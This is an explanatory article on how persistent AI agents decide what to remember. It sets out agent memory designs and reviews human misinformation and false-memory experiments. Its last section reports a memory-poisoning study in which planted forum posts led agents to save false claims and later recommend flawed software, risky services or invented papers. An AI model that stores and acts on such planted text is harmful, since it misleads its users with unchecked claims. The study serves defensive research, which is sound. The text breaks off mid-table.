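# Deciding what a persistent AI agent should remember: lessons from human false memory

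## What does it mean for an AI agent to store an experience?

A persistent agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, and carries information from one session to later ones. Its language model usually stays the same between sessions, so the agent stores an experience by writing notes about it in files or a database. The software later adds some of those notes to the model's input.

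An agent reads a lot of unchecked text, including web pages, forum posts and messages from strangers. If a sentence from one of these gets into its notes, the agent may treat it as fact in a later session. Similarly, psychologists have found since the 1970s that a detail suggested to a witness after an event can turn up in the witness's memory of it. Three safeguards appear in both human memory research and agent design: waiting before storing something, tracking its source, and checking it again on recall.

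### Session context, long-term memory and the raw log

OpenClaw, an open-source framework for persistent agents that spread quickly in early 2026, is a good concrete example because it keeps its memory in plain text files that anyone can open.

The session context is the text the model can see during the current session. In OpenClaw, it contains standing instructions, the conversation so far, tool output and any files the software has pulled in, according to *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). When a long conversation nears the context's size limit, the software replaces the older turns with a summary, a step developers call compaction. A reset clears the context altogether. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a larger context window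 improves recall within a session but passes nothing on to the next one, so larger windows in future models will not prevent this loss between sessions.

An agent's long-term memory is whatever information it keeps after a session ends. Most agents store this information as text. Designers can in principle write it into the model's weights instead, but individual facts are then hard to read, correct or delete.

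The raw log is the record of what the agent read, said and did. OpenClaw keeps it as a session transcript. Because nobody has cut or reworded it, the log is the best evidence of what happened, but it is also far too long to load every time.

OpenClaw divides these functions among several files.

| File | What it holds | When the model sees it |
|---|---|---|
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions, in short form | At the start of a session |
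| USER.md | The user's preferences, relationships and current projects | At the start of a session |
| Daily notes, one file per date | Observations, session summaries, loose context | When a search finds them; the last two days' notes also load after a manual reset |
| Session transcripts | The raw log | When a search finds them, if the user has turned on transcript indexing |
| DREAMS.md | Reports on what the software moved into MEMORY.md | Not loaded; people read it |

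The important distinction is between the daily notes and MEMORY.md. A daily note can be messy because it usually enters the model's context only after a search. A line in MEMORY.md is in context from the first turn, whatever the user asks about. Moving a statement from the daily notes to MEMORY.md is called promotion, and a statement that has not yet been promoted is a candidate memory. The agent's write policy is the set of rules that determine which statements to promote, when, and in what wording.

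Detail that exists only in the session context may be lost when compaction replaces that context with a summary. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the software therefore runs an extra turn, hidden from the user, just before compaction to remind the agent to save anything important. During this turn, the agent can only add text to the daily note. It cannot rewrite old entries, and the software rejects passages copied from what the note already contains. If the save fails, compaction goes ahead anyway. The size of the conversation therefore determines when a model must go through a long stretch of mixed material and decide in one pass what to keep.

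### From a forum post to an installed library

Suppose an agent checks a programming forum in the background every few hours. During one check, it reads a post recommending version X of a software library. The user never sees the post. Four days later, the user asks which version of the library to install.

Zhang and colleagues open with nearly the same story, but about an email from a colleague, and they then tested something close to the forum version. The OpenClaw release they studied, from 24 January 2026, ran background checks by default in the same session as the user's conversation. The text of the post would therefore enter the same context as the user's own words, and if the agent found nothing that needed attention, the chat window would show nothing.

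Lin and colleagues split the life of a stored memory into six phases, and the post can go wrong in a different way in each. In the *write* phase, the agent composes a note about the post, perhaps in the silent turn before compaction, and chooses its wording. In the *store* phase, the software indexes the note, merges it with others and may condense it. Condensing usually removes the hedges first, so the shorter entry tends to look more authoritative than its source. The *retrieve* phase begins when the user asks the question. If the note has reached MEMORY.md, the agent can already see it. Otherwise the agent has to search, and OpenClaw ranks search results by relevance multiplied by a factor that halves every thirty days, so a four-day-old note keeps about 91 percent of its score. The factor depends only on age, so a false note fades at the same rate as a true one written the same afternoon.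 In the *execute* phase, the agent answers or just runs the installation command.

The two remaining phases matter when the note spreads or someone finds the mistake. Under *share and propagate*, a second agent working from the same files picks up the recommendation without having visited the forum. Under *forget and rollback*, someone learns that version X has a security hole and tries to remove the note and everything the agent derived from it, which is harder than deleting a line. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* describes a command that removes the tracked entries derived from a chosen session, but the command leaves the original transcript in place and cannot find paraphrases that the software never tracked.

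The sequence is hard to police because nothing bad happens on the day the agent reads the post, and by the time it gives the bad advice, the post is no longer in view and may no longer exist.

OpenClaw has changed a good deal since January. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* describes a design that labels stored text by origin, keeps web text out of the process that fills MEMORY.md, and does not promote anything that came out of a background check. On paper, this breaks the chain at the write phase. But the developers acknowledge that the label depends on each tool declaring that its output came from the network, and reading a local file does not count. If an agent downloaded the forum page and then read the saved copy, the text could get past the safeguard. The developers also say that OpenClaw is not immune to every poisoning attack. The January design still illustrates the problem better,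 partly because researchers have measured it and partly because it is simpler to build.

### How widely used assistants save

The makers of the big consumer assistants face the same decision at a much larger scale, and they have recently moved in opposite directions on when to make it.

Claude, Anthropic's assistant, used to condense a user's chats into one overview that it refreshed every 24 hours, and a few organisations still have that version. In the current version, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves individual topics during the conversation, either at the user's request or on its own judgement. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, and Claude has the new date in the next conversation without being asked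 to remember it. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, also writes notes for itself during a session. It keeps an index named MEMORY.md, of which the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes load at the start of every conversation.

ChatGPT's memory first worked the way Claude's does now. The original feature, released in April 2024, saved memories only during a conversation, and mostly when the user gave a strong cue such as "remember". A year later OpenAI added a background process that reviews past chats and selects what to keep, and in June 2026 it rebuilt the whole system around that process, as OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains. ChatGPT can also draw on more material than before. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, uploaded files and, for some users, connected apps such as Gmail, so text written by other people can affect what the assistant remembers about its user.

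The test these products use to decide what to save bears directly on false memories. Anthropic describes Claude Code as deciding what to keep by whether it would be useful in a future conversation. That test is sensible, but it doesn't check whether a memory is true. "Version X is safe" could pass even if it were false, because it would be extremely useful if true.

A note can also outlast the only record that would show where it came from. Deleting a chat does not delete the memory entries Claude made from it, and the same is true of ChatGPT's saved memories. Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a set period but keeps the memory files indefinitely. There are decent reasons for this, since people who clear their chat history may still want the assistant to remember facts such as their job title.

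### Storing the event and storing the claim

The agent in the example could write either of two notes about the forum post:

- On 3 March a forum user recommended version X of the library.
- Version X of the library is safe.

The first note records an event, so if the agent copied the date and the version correctly, it stays true whatever anyone later discovers about version X. The second records a claim whose truth depends on the library, which the agent has not examined. Nothing in the post justifies inferring the second note from the first, but an agent summarizing in a hurry can easily do so because the second is shorter and answers the question a user is likely to ask.

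OpenClaw's developers plainly have this distinction in mind. One sample in their guide is an event note about a report from an untrusted source, with the condition that future sessions treat the report "as evidence only" until a trusted reviewer has confirmed it.

Summaries can overstate a user's claims even when nobody is attacking the agent. Lin and colleagues warn that a summariser with full write permission can turn a user's tentative remark into an apparent fact. They cite a test called PASB, in which a user makes a claim in one session and the researchers question the agent in a new one. The stored notes sometimes expressed the claim more confidently than the user had, and when the researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less.

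Some memories may be better stored as instructions than as events. Entries in OpenClaw's USER.md are written as instructions ("Prefer", "Never") rather than observations about what the user once said, because models follow a preference more reliably when it is phrased as a directive. This seems right for preferences. Users are the authority on whether they like short answers, so little is lost by leaving out that they said so. But a stranger on a forum doesn't have that authority on whether a library is secure. Storing a claim as an event also has a drawback, because the agent still has to work out in a later session whether the claim is true.

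### Two ways to get it wrong

A write policy can store what is false, and it can discard what is true and needed.

The first error, false promotion, occurs when the agent promotes a candidate memory to the status of fact when it does not deserve that status in that form, even if it is not outright false. The recommendation of version X might have been an unsupported guess. It might have been correct in March but outdated in April, after somebody published a security flaw. Or it might hold for a test machine but fail on a public server.

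For the second error, suppose that in the same week the user mentions in passing that the company's server cannot run anything newer than version W. The agent does not save this. Four days later it recommends X, and the installation breaks. No one deceived the agent, and its memory files contain no false statements.

An agent can avoid storing falsehoods by storing nothing, or avoid losing facts by storing everything, at least until it has stored too much to search. Actual designs fall between these extremes. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes a similar tradeoff, in which writing to memory eagerly captures the most information but accumulates noise and private data, while delayed or selective writing can miss a rare fact that matters later.

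A false promotion is easier to notice than an omission because it leaves a line in a file that a person can read and object to. But an omission from MEMORY.md need not be final, because the remark about the server may survive in a daily note or in the raw log, and a search can recover it if something prompts the agent to look. The measures a developer chooses will penalise one error more than the other. OpenAI, for instance, wants ChatGPT's memory to carry useful context forward, follow the user's preferences, and stay current. The first two goals mainly penalise forgetting and the third penalises stale notes, but none covers a claim that was already false when the assistant saved it. Security tests can err in the other direction, since an agent that never writes anything would pass a test that counted only poisoned notes.

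### Borrowed words

Psychologists commonly divide human memory into three stages. During encoding, a person perceives something and forms an initial memory trace, which is already selective and influenced by their expectations. During consolidation, the brain stabilises and reorganises the trace over hours, and in some cases years. During retrieval, the person reconstructs the event from what remains of the trace, their general knowledge and the cue that prompted the attempt.

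Writing, merging and searching notes resemble human memory, and engineers have borrowed terms from it. OpenClaw and OpenAI both call their background consolidation "dreaming". Han and colleagues also use such terms, but only as a vocabulary for design, and they warn of the mistake each one invites. An episode that an agent retrieves is an engineered record, not a recollection. Compressing or deleting notes follows a policy that somebody chose and does not reproduce what a brain does in sleep. Describing memory as updating in response to surprise can lead people to overlook the need for explicit checks, audit logs and a way to undo changes. The shared terms are not evidence that an agent remembers as a person does.

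Some differences between agent and human memory help the agent. If its raw log survives, it can compare its note with the original text word for word, whereas a person has no transcript of last Tuesday to check. But an agent that keeps no log loses whatever it didn't write down, while people retain a good deal without deciding to. Mistakes in a text file also remain however often the agent reads it, because recall doesn't change the note unless the designer lets the agent write to the file afterwards.

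## How does a suggested detail become part of a person's memory?

Most of what psychologists know about suggestion and memory comes from experiments with three stages. Participants first see an event, usually in slides or a video. They then read or hear an account of it that contains a false detail. Finally, they take a memory test on the original event. Researchers compare their results with those of a control group whose account left out the false detail. If the misled group is less accurate, psychologists call the difference the misinformation effect.

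Even a slight suggestion can add a detail to a person's memory. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people a video of a car accident, then asked some of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other and others how fast they were going when they "hit" each other. According to PsyBlog's *What Is The Misinformation Effect?*, the "smashed" group was more likely to remember broken glass, though the video showed none and nobody had mentioned any. In another early experiment, Loftus asked people about a film with no barn in it: "How fast was the white sports car going when it passed the barn?" Questions like this made people more likely to report the missing object later.

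### The stop sign experiments

The best-known version of the design comes from Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*. They showed participants slides of a red Datsun driving up to a corner, turning right and knocking down a pedestrian. Half saw a stop sign at the corner and half saw a yield sign.

In the first main experiment, 195 students saw thirty slides for about three seconds each and then answered twenty questions. Question 17 asked some students whether another car had passed the Datsun "while it was stopped at the stop sign" and asked the others the same question about a yield sign. For about half the students, it named the wrong sign. The students read an unrelated story for twenty minutes, then looked at pairs of slides and picked the one in each pair that they had seen before. Of the students whose question had named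 the right sign, 75 percent chose correctly, compared with 41 percent of those whose question had named the wrong one, which is below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

That 34-point gap overstates the damage, because the students in the comparison group had just read a reminder of the correct answer. In their last experiment, Loftus and colleagues used different objects and included a control group that read nothing about them. Misled students who had seen a pair of skis, for example, read about a shovel instead. The control group answered correctly 71 percent of the time, and the misled group 55 percent.

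A larger experiment with 648 students tested whether timing matters. Students took the memory test immediately or after twenty minutes, one day, two days or a week. Some answered the misleading question right after the slides, and others just before the test. Averaged over the four longer delays, 46 percent of the students misled early chose the right sign, compared with 31.5 percent of those misled late. Loftus and colleagues suggested that a weaker memory is easier to alter.

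The late question may have misled more students because they had a fresher memory of the false sign, rather than because their memory of the slides had faded. The design cannot separate these explanations. Loftus and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote, adding that a fuller design would have needed nearly three times as many students. They also cited an experiment by Dooling and Christiaansen in which early misinformation did more harm than late misinformation. That experiment concerned a famous person about whom participants already knew a great deal, and neither team could explain the difference. The claim that misinformation works best when the original memory has faded is therefore reasonable for a minor visual detail but less secure as a general rule.

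The basic effect has held up well. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2025), in *The misinformation effect*, repeated the timing experiment online, using a crash filmed in the video game *Grand Theft Auto* and misleading statements from supposed fellow witnesses. A database of replications, FORRT's *Semantic integration of verbal information into a visual memory*, lists the replication as successful because misled participants again reported the correct sign less often than controls. The size of the effect is less certain. A first version of the meta-analysis *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* put the pooled effect size at 0.74 (95 percent confidence interval 0.26 to 1.22). About 92 percent of the variation between results reflected real differences between conditions rather than chance, so a single number can't describe how suggestible people are.

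### What happens to the original memory?

A wrong answer on the test could have several causes. The false sign might have overwritten the true one in memory. Both might survive, with the newer one easier to retrieve. The person might never have taken in the true sign and filled the gap with the questionnaire's version. Or the person might remember both signs and trust the questionnaire more. According to Szpitalak and Polczyk, the most popular explanation today is that people remember the false detail but misjudge where they came across it.

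Overwriting is the hardest of these explanations to prove, because if a person fails to recall the stop sign, someone can always argue that the right cue would bring the memory back. Loftus and colleagues conceded that their data could not settle whether overwriting had occurred.

In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza pointed out that the standard test can produce a misinformation effect even if nobody's memory has suffered. Suppose, for example, that out of 100 witnesses, 40 remember the stop sign and 60 do not. Without misinformation, the 60 guess, half of them guess right, and the group scores 70 percent. If a questionnaire mentions a yield sign, 30 of the 60 might choose the yield sign on the test because they read about it. The other 30 guess, and 15 of them are right. The group's score falls to 55 percent, even though the same 40 people still remember the stop sign.

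McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore devised a modified test, which leaves out the misinformation and offers a choice between the original detail and a new one, such as a no-entry sign. In the example, all 60 people without a memory of the sign now have to guess, so the group scores 70 percent whether or not it was misled. But if the yield sign had erased the memories of, say, ten of the 40 who remember it, the misled group would score 65 percent. Szpitalak and Polczyk (2021) report in *Mediators and Moderators of Reinforced Self-Affirmation* that McCloskey and Zaragoza found no difference between misled and control participants.

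This is strong evidence against widespread overwriting, but misinformation can still interfere with memory. Later work with the modified test found that misled people were as accurate as controls but took longer to answer, whether they were right or wrong. The original effect can also do harm, because a witness who never noticed the sign and now sincerely reports a yield sign is still giving false testimony.

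Some people may have had no memory of the sign, leaving a gap for the misinformation to fill. Loftus and colleagues asked 90 people to add whatever they remembered to a diagram of the accident scene, and 45 percent put in the correct sign. When the diagram already had a car near the corner, which drew attention to that spot, 60 percent of those who had seen the stop sign and 52 percent of those who had seen the yield sign got it right. So about half had taken in the sign, and the rest may or may not have. The timing experiment suggests that gap-filling may play an even larger part. Control participants were at chance after two days, so they had hardly any memory of the sign left to overwrite, yet late misinformation had its strongest effect then.

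In the fifty-year meta-analysis, the misinformation effect tended to be larger when the control group remembered the details better. One would expect the opposite if the effect came only from people who had no memory of the details. Part of this pattern may be arithmetic, because accuracy that is already low cannot fall much further.

Brain imaging gives some support to the idea that the original and suggested details both survive. In *Cross-stage neural pattern similarity in the hippocampus predicts false memory*, researchers scanned participants during the event, the misleading account and the test. In the hippocampus, a region important for forming memories of events, they found some activity patterns that matched the original information and others that matched the misinformation. The two kinds of pattern competed when participants gave false answers. This evidence is correlational, but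 it is hard to explain if the misinformation simply replaced the original memory.

The evidence is mixed on whether people knowingly defer to the other account. After one of their tests, Loftus and colleagues told participants that the questionnaire might have mentioned the wrong sign, and asked which sign they had seen and which they had read about. Of the 17 misled people who had chosen wrongly, only two (12 percent) got both answers right. That suggests few were knowingly deferring, although 17 is a small group. In a later experiment that Szpitalak and Polczyk describe, many people who had answered in line with the misinformation could correctly say, after a full explanation, what each source had contained. In another study, some participants gave the false answer even when they could consult both the original and the misleading account during the test, so their errors can't have been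 failures of memory.

Szpitalak and Polczyk tested the trust explanation by trying to raise people's confidence. They had participants write down their greatest achievements and then gave them positive feedback about their memory. In three experiments, this made participants less likely to go along with the misinformation. The effect depended on participants' confidence in their memory, not on their general self-confidence.

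Different explanations may apply to different people in the same group. One witness may have missed the sign, another may find the newer version easier to retrieve, and a third may remember both signs but defer to the questionnaire. The fifty-year meta-analysis also concludes that the effect comes from both memory processes and the strategies people use when answering a test.

### Missing the contradiction

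People are more likely to absorb a false detail if they do not notice that it conflicts with what they saw. Psychologists call this the discrepancy detection principle, and it would help explain why misinformation does more harm once a memory has faded.

In choice blindness experiments, researchers ask people to make a choice, secretly swap it for another, and see whether they notice. In a study by Cochran and colleagues, which *Self-delivered misinformation* summarises, witnesses picked a suspect and later saw a manipulated version of their own choice. Of those who missed the switch, 54 percent later changed their pick. Of those who changed, 57 percent did so in the direction of the manipulation, which is about three in ten of everyone who missed the switch. In another study, where researchers altered people's answers about their own past rule-breaking, people missed only about 10 percent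 of the changes.

People may not reliably reject a suggested detail even when it is blatantly false. Loftus reported in 1979 that participants resisted such a detail and, after seeing it, also became more resistant to subtler ones. O'Donnell and Chan (2025), in *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?*, repeated the study under a plan registered in advance and replicated neither result. In *Misinformation: are people susceptible to blatant error?*, Loftus (2025) acknowledges this. Even a witness who notices a conflict still has to decide which version to believe, and may choose the wrong one.

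### Repetition and the number of witnesses

Three people independently reporting a blue cap is normally better evidence than one person reporting it three times. *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase…* (O'Donnell, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this difference affects people's memories. Most earlier studies could not separate the effect of more witnesses from the effect of repetition, because each additional witness also added a repetition. An exception was Foster and colleagues (2012), who found that repetition reduced accuracy while the number of witnesses had no effect. But their participants could tell that a witness was new only from a different number on the transcript's cover page, which they might have ignored.

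O'Donnell and colleagues first ran a similar experiment with 267 students. The students watched twenty minutes of a television drama about a bank robbery, did Sudoku puzzles for fifteen minutes, and read three interview transcripts. For each student, the transcripts included six false details, such as the wrong name for the bank, and left another six details unmentioned. The false details appeared either once or three times, and the transcripts came from either one witness or three. Students then chose between the correct detail and the false one.

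In a second experiment, with 268 students, actresses performed the interviews on video. The three witnesses had different faces, voices, hair and mannerisms, so they were hard to mistake for one person.

Both experiments compared three exposures to each false detail with a single exposure, which was arranged in two ways. Either one interview contained all six false details and the other two contained none, or each interview contained two different ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about the details that the interviews misstated.

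| Experiment and type of single exposure | False detail given once | Given three times | One witness | Three witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, all in one interview | 56 | 46 | 49 | 52 |
| Transcripts, spread over three | 56 | 46 | 51 | 51 |
| Videos, all in one interview | 61 | 54 | 58 | 57 |
| Videos, spread over three | 57 | 54 | 57 | 54 |

Repetition made a statistically significant difference in the first three rows but not the fourth. O'Donnell and colleagues attributed the exception to sampling error. That may be right, but they proposed it only after seeing the result, and the fourth row is arguably one of the fairer comparisons because every student in it encountered misinformation in all three interviews. Their pooled estimate, based on 19 effect sizes from 12 studies, is better evidence. In that analysis, repetition increased the misinformation effect by a moderate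 amount (g = 0.38, 95 percent interval 0.18 to 0.59, where g is a difference measured in standard deviations).

The number of witnesses made no significant difference in any row. Pooling these results with those of Foster and colleagues gave an effect of −0.01, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.15. The eight pooled estimates come from two research projects with nearly the same design, so this finding is narrower than the one about repetition.

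The likely explanation is fluency, the ease with which something comes to mind. A claim people have seen three times feels familiar, and they treat familiarity as a sign of truth without working out where it came from. In experiments by Weaver and colleagues, people who read the same opinion three times from one member of a focus group thought more of the group shared it, even though the same name was attached each time.

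However, an earlier study by Mitchell and Zaragoza found that false suggestions misled people more when they came through a mix of print, audio and video than when they were repeated in one medium. That study asked participants where they remembered each item from, whereas O'Donnell and colleagues only asked which detail was correct. People may take more notice of sources when a test forces them to. O'Donnell and colleagues also gave at most three repetitions within ten to twenty minutes, while a real witness might hear a rumour many times over several months.

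Misinformation also made the students' confidence a much weaker guide to accuracy. Students who were more confident were more often right about details the interviews had not misstated. For misstated details, accuracy in the transcript experiment stayed near chance at every level of confidence, and in the video experiment it rose clearly above chance only at the highest level.

### Imagining an event

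The suggestion can also come from a person's own imagination. In studies of imagination inflation, participants rate how likely it is that various things happened to them as children, such as getting stuck in a tree. They then imagine some of the events they rated unlikely in detail and rate the whole list again. In the first such study, by Garry and colleagues in 1996, ratings rose for 34 percent of the events that people had imagined and 25 percent of those they had not.

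*Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* (Brewin and Andrews, 2016) reviewed 19 sets of results. Of the 17 that properly tested whether imagining an event increases belief that it happened, 11 showed a significant increase. But the increase was usually a point or less on an eight-point scale, and the average rating stayed in the half of the scale nearer to "did not happen". Only a minority of participants changed their ratings.

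The one big exception was a study by Sharman and Barnier, in which average belief rose from about 2 to 5.5. The events in that study were vague and common, such as giving someone a gift for no special reason, so imagining them may have reminded people of things they had really done.

### Getting lost in a mall

Memory implantation studies go further and try to create a memory of a childhood event that never happened. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) describes the original study, which Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell published in 1995. Each of the 24 participants received a booklet of four childhood stories, including three true ones supplied by a relative. The researchers made up the fourth, in which the participant got lost in a shopping mall at about age five, cried, and was helped by an elderly woman. The relative confirmed that nothing like this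 had happened and provided details to make the story convincing, such as where the family used to shop. Participants wrote down what they remembered of each event and then had two interviews over the following weeks. About a quarter came to remember the false event fully or in part.

The study had only 24 participants and did not clearly define a partial memory. In 2023 Gillian Murphy and colleagues repeated it with 123 participants, written coding rules and a plan registered in advance. Trained coders judged that 35 percent had a false memory, though only 8 percent had a full one. The number of participants with a false memory grew from the booklet to the second interview. Similarly, in an older study by Hyman and colleagues, nobody recalled the false event in the first interview, but about a quarter did by the third.

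Murphy and colleagues also asked the participants themselves whether they remembered being lost, and only 14 percent said they did. Another 52 percent believed it had happened but had no memory of it. The 1,006 mock jurors who were shown transcripts were easier to convince, and took the false stories for real memories 39 percent of the time.

Such gaps are at the centre of a long dispute over how common false memories are. Brewin and Andrews distinguish believing that an event happened, having some experience of recalling it, such as a mental image, and being confident that the image is accurate. A person can know from photographs that they visited New York at the age of two and recall nothing of the trip. Only recollection together with confidence counts, for Brewin and Andrews, as a full memory. Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence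 of False Memories*, replied that the right way to get an overall rate is to go back to the original interviews and code them afresh, which Scoboria and colleagues had done for eight studies. The answer depends heavily on the definition:

| What counts as a false memory | Evidence | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any recollection, even an image or a speculation | Studies pooled by Brewin and Andrews | 47% |
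| Recollection held with confidence | The same review | 15% |
| A complete or substantial memory | Eight recoded studies cited by Nash and colleagues | 22%, plus 9% partial |
| Coders see a full or partial memory | The 2023 replication | 35% |
| The participant reports a memory | The 2023 replication | 14% |

The two sides also disagree about what these rates imply for therapy, where therapists might lead patients to "remember" abuse. Nash and colleagues reject 15 percent as an upper limit because they see the experiments as a weak imitation of therapy. A graduate student meets a volunteer a few times over a week or two, whereas a therapist may see a vulnerable client for months. Brewin and Andrews point out that the experiments are in one way more forceful, because a therapist is unlikely to offer a parent's word or a doctored photograph as proof. Both points are fair. The first suggests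 that the rate in therapy could be higher than in the laboratory, and the second that it could be lower, so the laboratory figures are a poor guide to it.

More recently, Andrews and Brewin used transcripts of the 2023 replication to count how many of the story's six core details, such as crying or meeting an elderly woman, each person recalled. The 43 people whom the coders had judged to have a false memory recalled an average of 1.5 details, even counting uncertain or altered versions. About half described a different event that might really have happened, such as getting lost somewhere else. Andrews and Brewin concluded that the true rate of false memories could be as low as 4 percent.

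Drouin and colleagues also describe the replies. Murphy and Greene object that the six details were badly chosen. One was the child's age, which none of the people with full memories mentioned, yet the count gave it as much weight as being lost. Wade and colleagues, including Loftus, argue that genuine memories also have gaps and errors, and that a false memory containing pieces of real experience is still false.

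This last point is the hardest to settle. Hyman, who ran several of the early studies, observed that people who talked about related experiences in the first interviews were more likely to have a false memory by the end, which suggests they built it partly from real experiences. But someone who really was lost in a supermarket, and whose mother has forgotten it, would sound much the same in a transcript. Events that few people have experienced are a cleaner test, but false memories of them are harder to implant. In one small study by Pezdek and colleagues, 15 percent of participants accepted a story about being lost in a mall and none accepted one about receiving an enema.

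People other than students also form false memories of this kind, including memories of events in adulthood. Lommen, Engelhard and van den Hout (2013), in *Susceptibility to long-term misinformation effect outside of the laboratory*, interviewed Dutch soldiers two months after they had served in Afghanistan and mentioned an incident that never took place. Seven months later, 26 percent reported on a questionnaire that they had experienced it, although they had denied it in the interview. The questionnaire did not measure how many of them could picture the incident and how many only believed it had happened.

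A false belief can affect what people do even if they have no vivid memory of the event. In another group of experiments that Brewin and Andrews review, researchers told participants that, based on their questionnaire answers, they had probably been sick after eating a certain food as children. Many came to think this more likely without remembering it happening, and in some studies the suggestion changed how much of the food participants ate in the laboratory.

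## Do AI agents store suggestions as facts?

Zhang and colleagues ran a close counterpart of the human misinformation experiments on OpenClaw agents. They had the agents read a false claim during a background check, gave them unrelated work, and later asked them a question related to the claim. The agents often wrote the claim into long-term memory and acted on it in a new session, but only if the user had asked them to save something.

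### A private copy of Moltbook

Moltbook is a forum similar to Reddit whose members are mostly AI agents. It opened in late January 2026 and claimed more than 1.5 million registered agents within weeks. An experiment on Moltbook would have exposed other people's agents to false posts, so Zhang and colleagues built a private copy, MissClaw, from its open-source code. Each run used a new community with no earlier posts or votes.

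The researchers wrote nine scenarios. In three, a post about a real software package recommends a release with a known security flaw, although a slightly later release is safe. In another three, it recommends the riskier of two invented cryptocurrency services. In the remaining three, it praises an academic paper that does not exist. The posts contain no hidden commands and read like ordinary forum advice.

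The researchers tested five agents, all running on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 with the same tools. The agents differed only in a file describing their personality, which was Bold, Cheerful, Curious, Wise or Skeptical. The Skeptical agent's file, for example, includes instructions to ask for sources and question popular opinions. The researchers counted an agent as misled if it recommended the flawed option without mentioning the risk, or cited the invented paper. Claude Haiku 4.5 also graded the responses, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

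### Why agreement mattered more than authority

In the first study, the agents received their question immediately after the background check, in the same session. Zhang and colleagues varied whether a moderator or an ordinary member had written the post, and whether the comments all agreed with it. A moderator's post with unanimous comments misled the Bold agent in 61.1 percent of runs and the Skeptical agent in 16.7 percent. The average across the five agents was 47 percent.

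Unanimous support in the comments mattered more than the poster's rank. An ordinary member's post still had a substantial effect if every comment supported it, but a moderator's post lost much of its effect once a single comment expressed doubt. Agreement in the comments mattered most for posts about the invented papers.

Zhang and colleagues compare this to human conformity, but a simpler explanation may be that a moderator's badge is little evidence that a software release is secure, whereas several commenters who report running it without trouble seem to offer separate evidence. The comparison was also not quite even, because the researchers removed consensus by adding a doubtful comment, which gave the agent a specific reason to distrust the post. Each supportive comment also repeated the claim, so the study cannot separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the number of commenters.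 In people, repetition increases the misinformation effect, but the number of witnesses seems not to. The result is worrying under any of these explanations, because opening five accounts is much easier than becoming a moderator.

At this stage, giving the agents a web search tool lowered the average only from 47 to 44 percent, partly because the agents did not have to use the tool and sometimes trusted the post even after searching.

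### Saving the claim

The second study tested whether the claim would persist after a reset. After the background check and some ordinary tasks, the user either asked the agent to save its notes, wording the request in one of four ways, or did not ask. The researchers then started a new session and asked the agent the question without mentioning the forum.

In a third study, the false post was one of twenty in a community where new harmless posts kept appearing. OpenClaw could also trim old tool output from the context, as it normally does. The table gives percentages of runs for both studies.

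| What the user asked | Single post: saved | Single post: misled later | Single post: misled later, with web search | One post in twenty: saved | One post in twenty: misled later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To jot down anything interesting | 26.7 | 17.8 | 11.1 | 8.9 | 4.4 |
| To save what it had learned | 40.0 | 24.4 | 11.1 | 17.8 | 11.1 |
| To save everything important | 64.4 | 42.2 | 22.2 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
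| To review the session and save useful findings to MEMORY.md | 91.1 | 75.6 | 42.2 | 28.9 | 17.8 |

None of the requests mentioned the false claim. The last request is one a conscientious user might make, but it led the agent to save the claim in nine runs out of ten.

The row of zeros serves as a control. When the agents had saved nothing, none of them gave a misled answer in the new session, so the errors in the other rows very probably came from the notes. The zeros also mean that background reading alone never put a claim into long-term memory in these studies, but that is less reassuring for the many assistants that now decide for themselves when to save.

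Web search helped more in the second study than in the first, but unevenly. With the strongest save request, it cut the rate from 73.3 to 20 percent for the cryptocurrency services, but only from 80 to 60 percent for the software packages. The smaller drop for the packages may seem surprising, because their flaws were public knowledge, while the services did not exist. Perhaps finding no trace of a service made the agents suspicious, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

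The results for one post in twenty better reflect casual browsing, but they are rough. The percentages are consistent with 45 runs per condition, one for each combination of agent and scenario, so 28.9 percent is 13 runs and 17.8 percent is eight. The apparent dip in saving at the fourth level is a difference of two runs. Even a low rate could matter, though, for an agent that visits the forum every few hours for months.

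These findings apply to one small model and to the OpenClaw release of 24 January 2026. A fix proposed on 16 February removes background checks from the session transcript if they found nothing to report. Zhang and colleagues did not test it, but they argue that the risk remains as long as background checks share a context with the user's conversation. OpenClaw's newer design, which labels text by origin, goes further than that fix.

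### Four human experiments as tests for agents

Most of the agents in these studies had no earlier memory that contradicted the false claim, like a witness who never noticed the stop sign. To test whether a false claim can displace a true one, researchers have to give the agent the true one first.

*Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) applies a test called MemProbe to six memory systems, which are programs that write, organise and search notes for a model. The test adapts four kinds of experiment on human memory.

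| Paradigm | In people | In MemProbe |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | People learn to pair A with B, then A with C, and try to recall one of the pairs | A fact changes, or a similar fact competes with it |
| Misinformation | People receive misleading information after an event | A source of varying reliability contradicts a stored fact |
| Consolidation strength | People learn some things more thoroughly than others, which makes them harder to displace | New evidence challenges a fact with more or less earlier support |
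| Reconsolidation window | People recall a memory, which may make it changeable for a time | A session may bring up the old fact before new evidence arrives |

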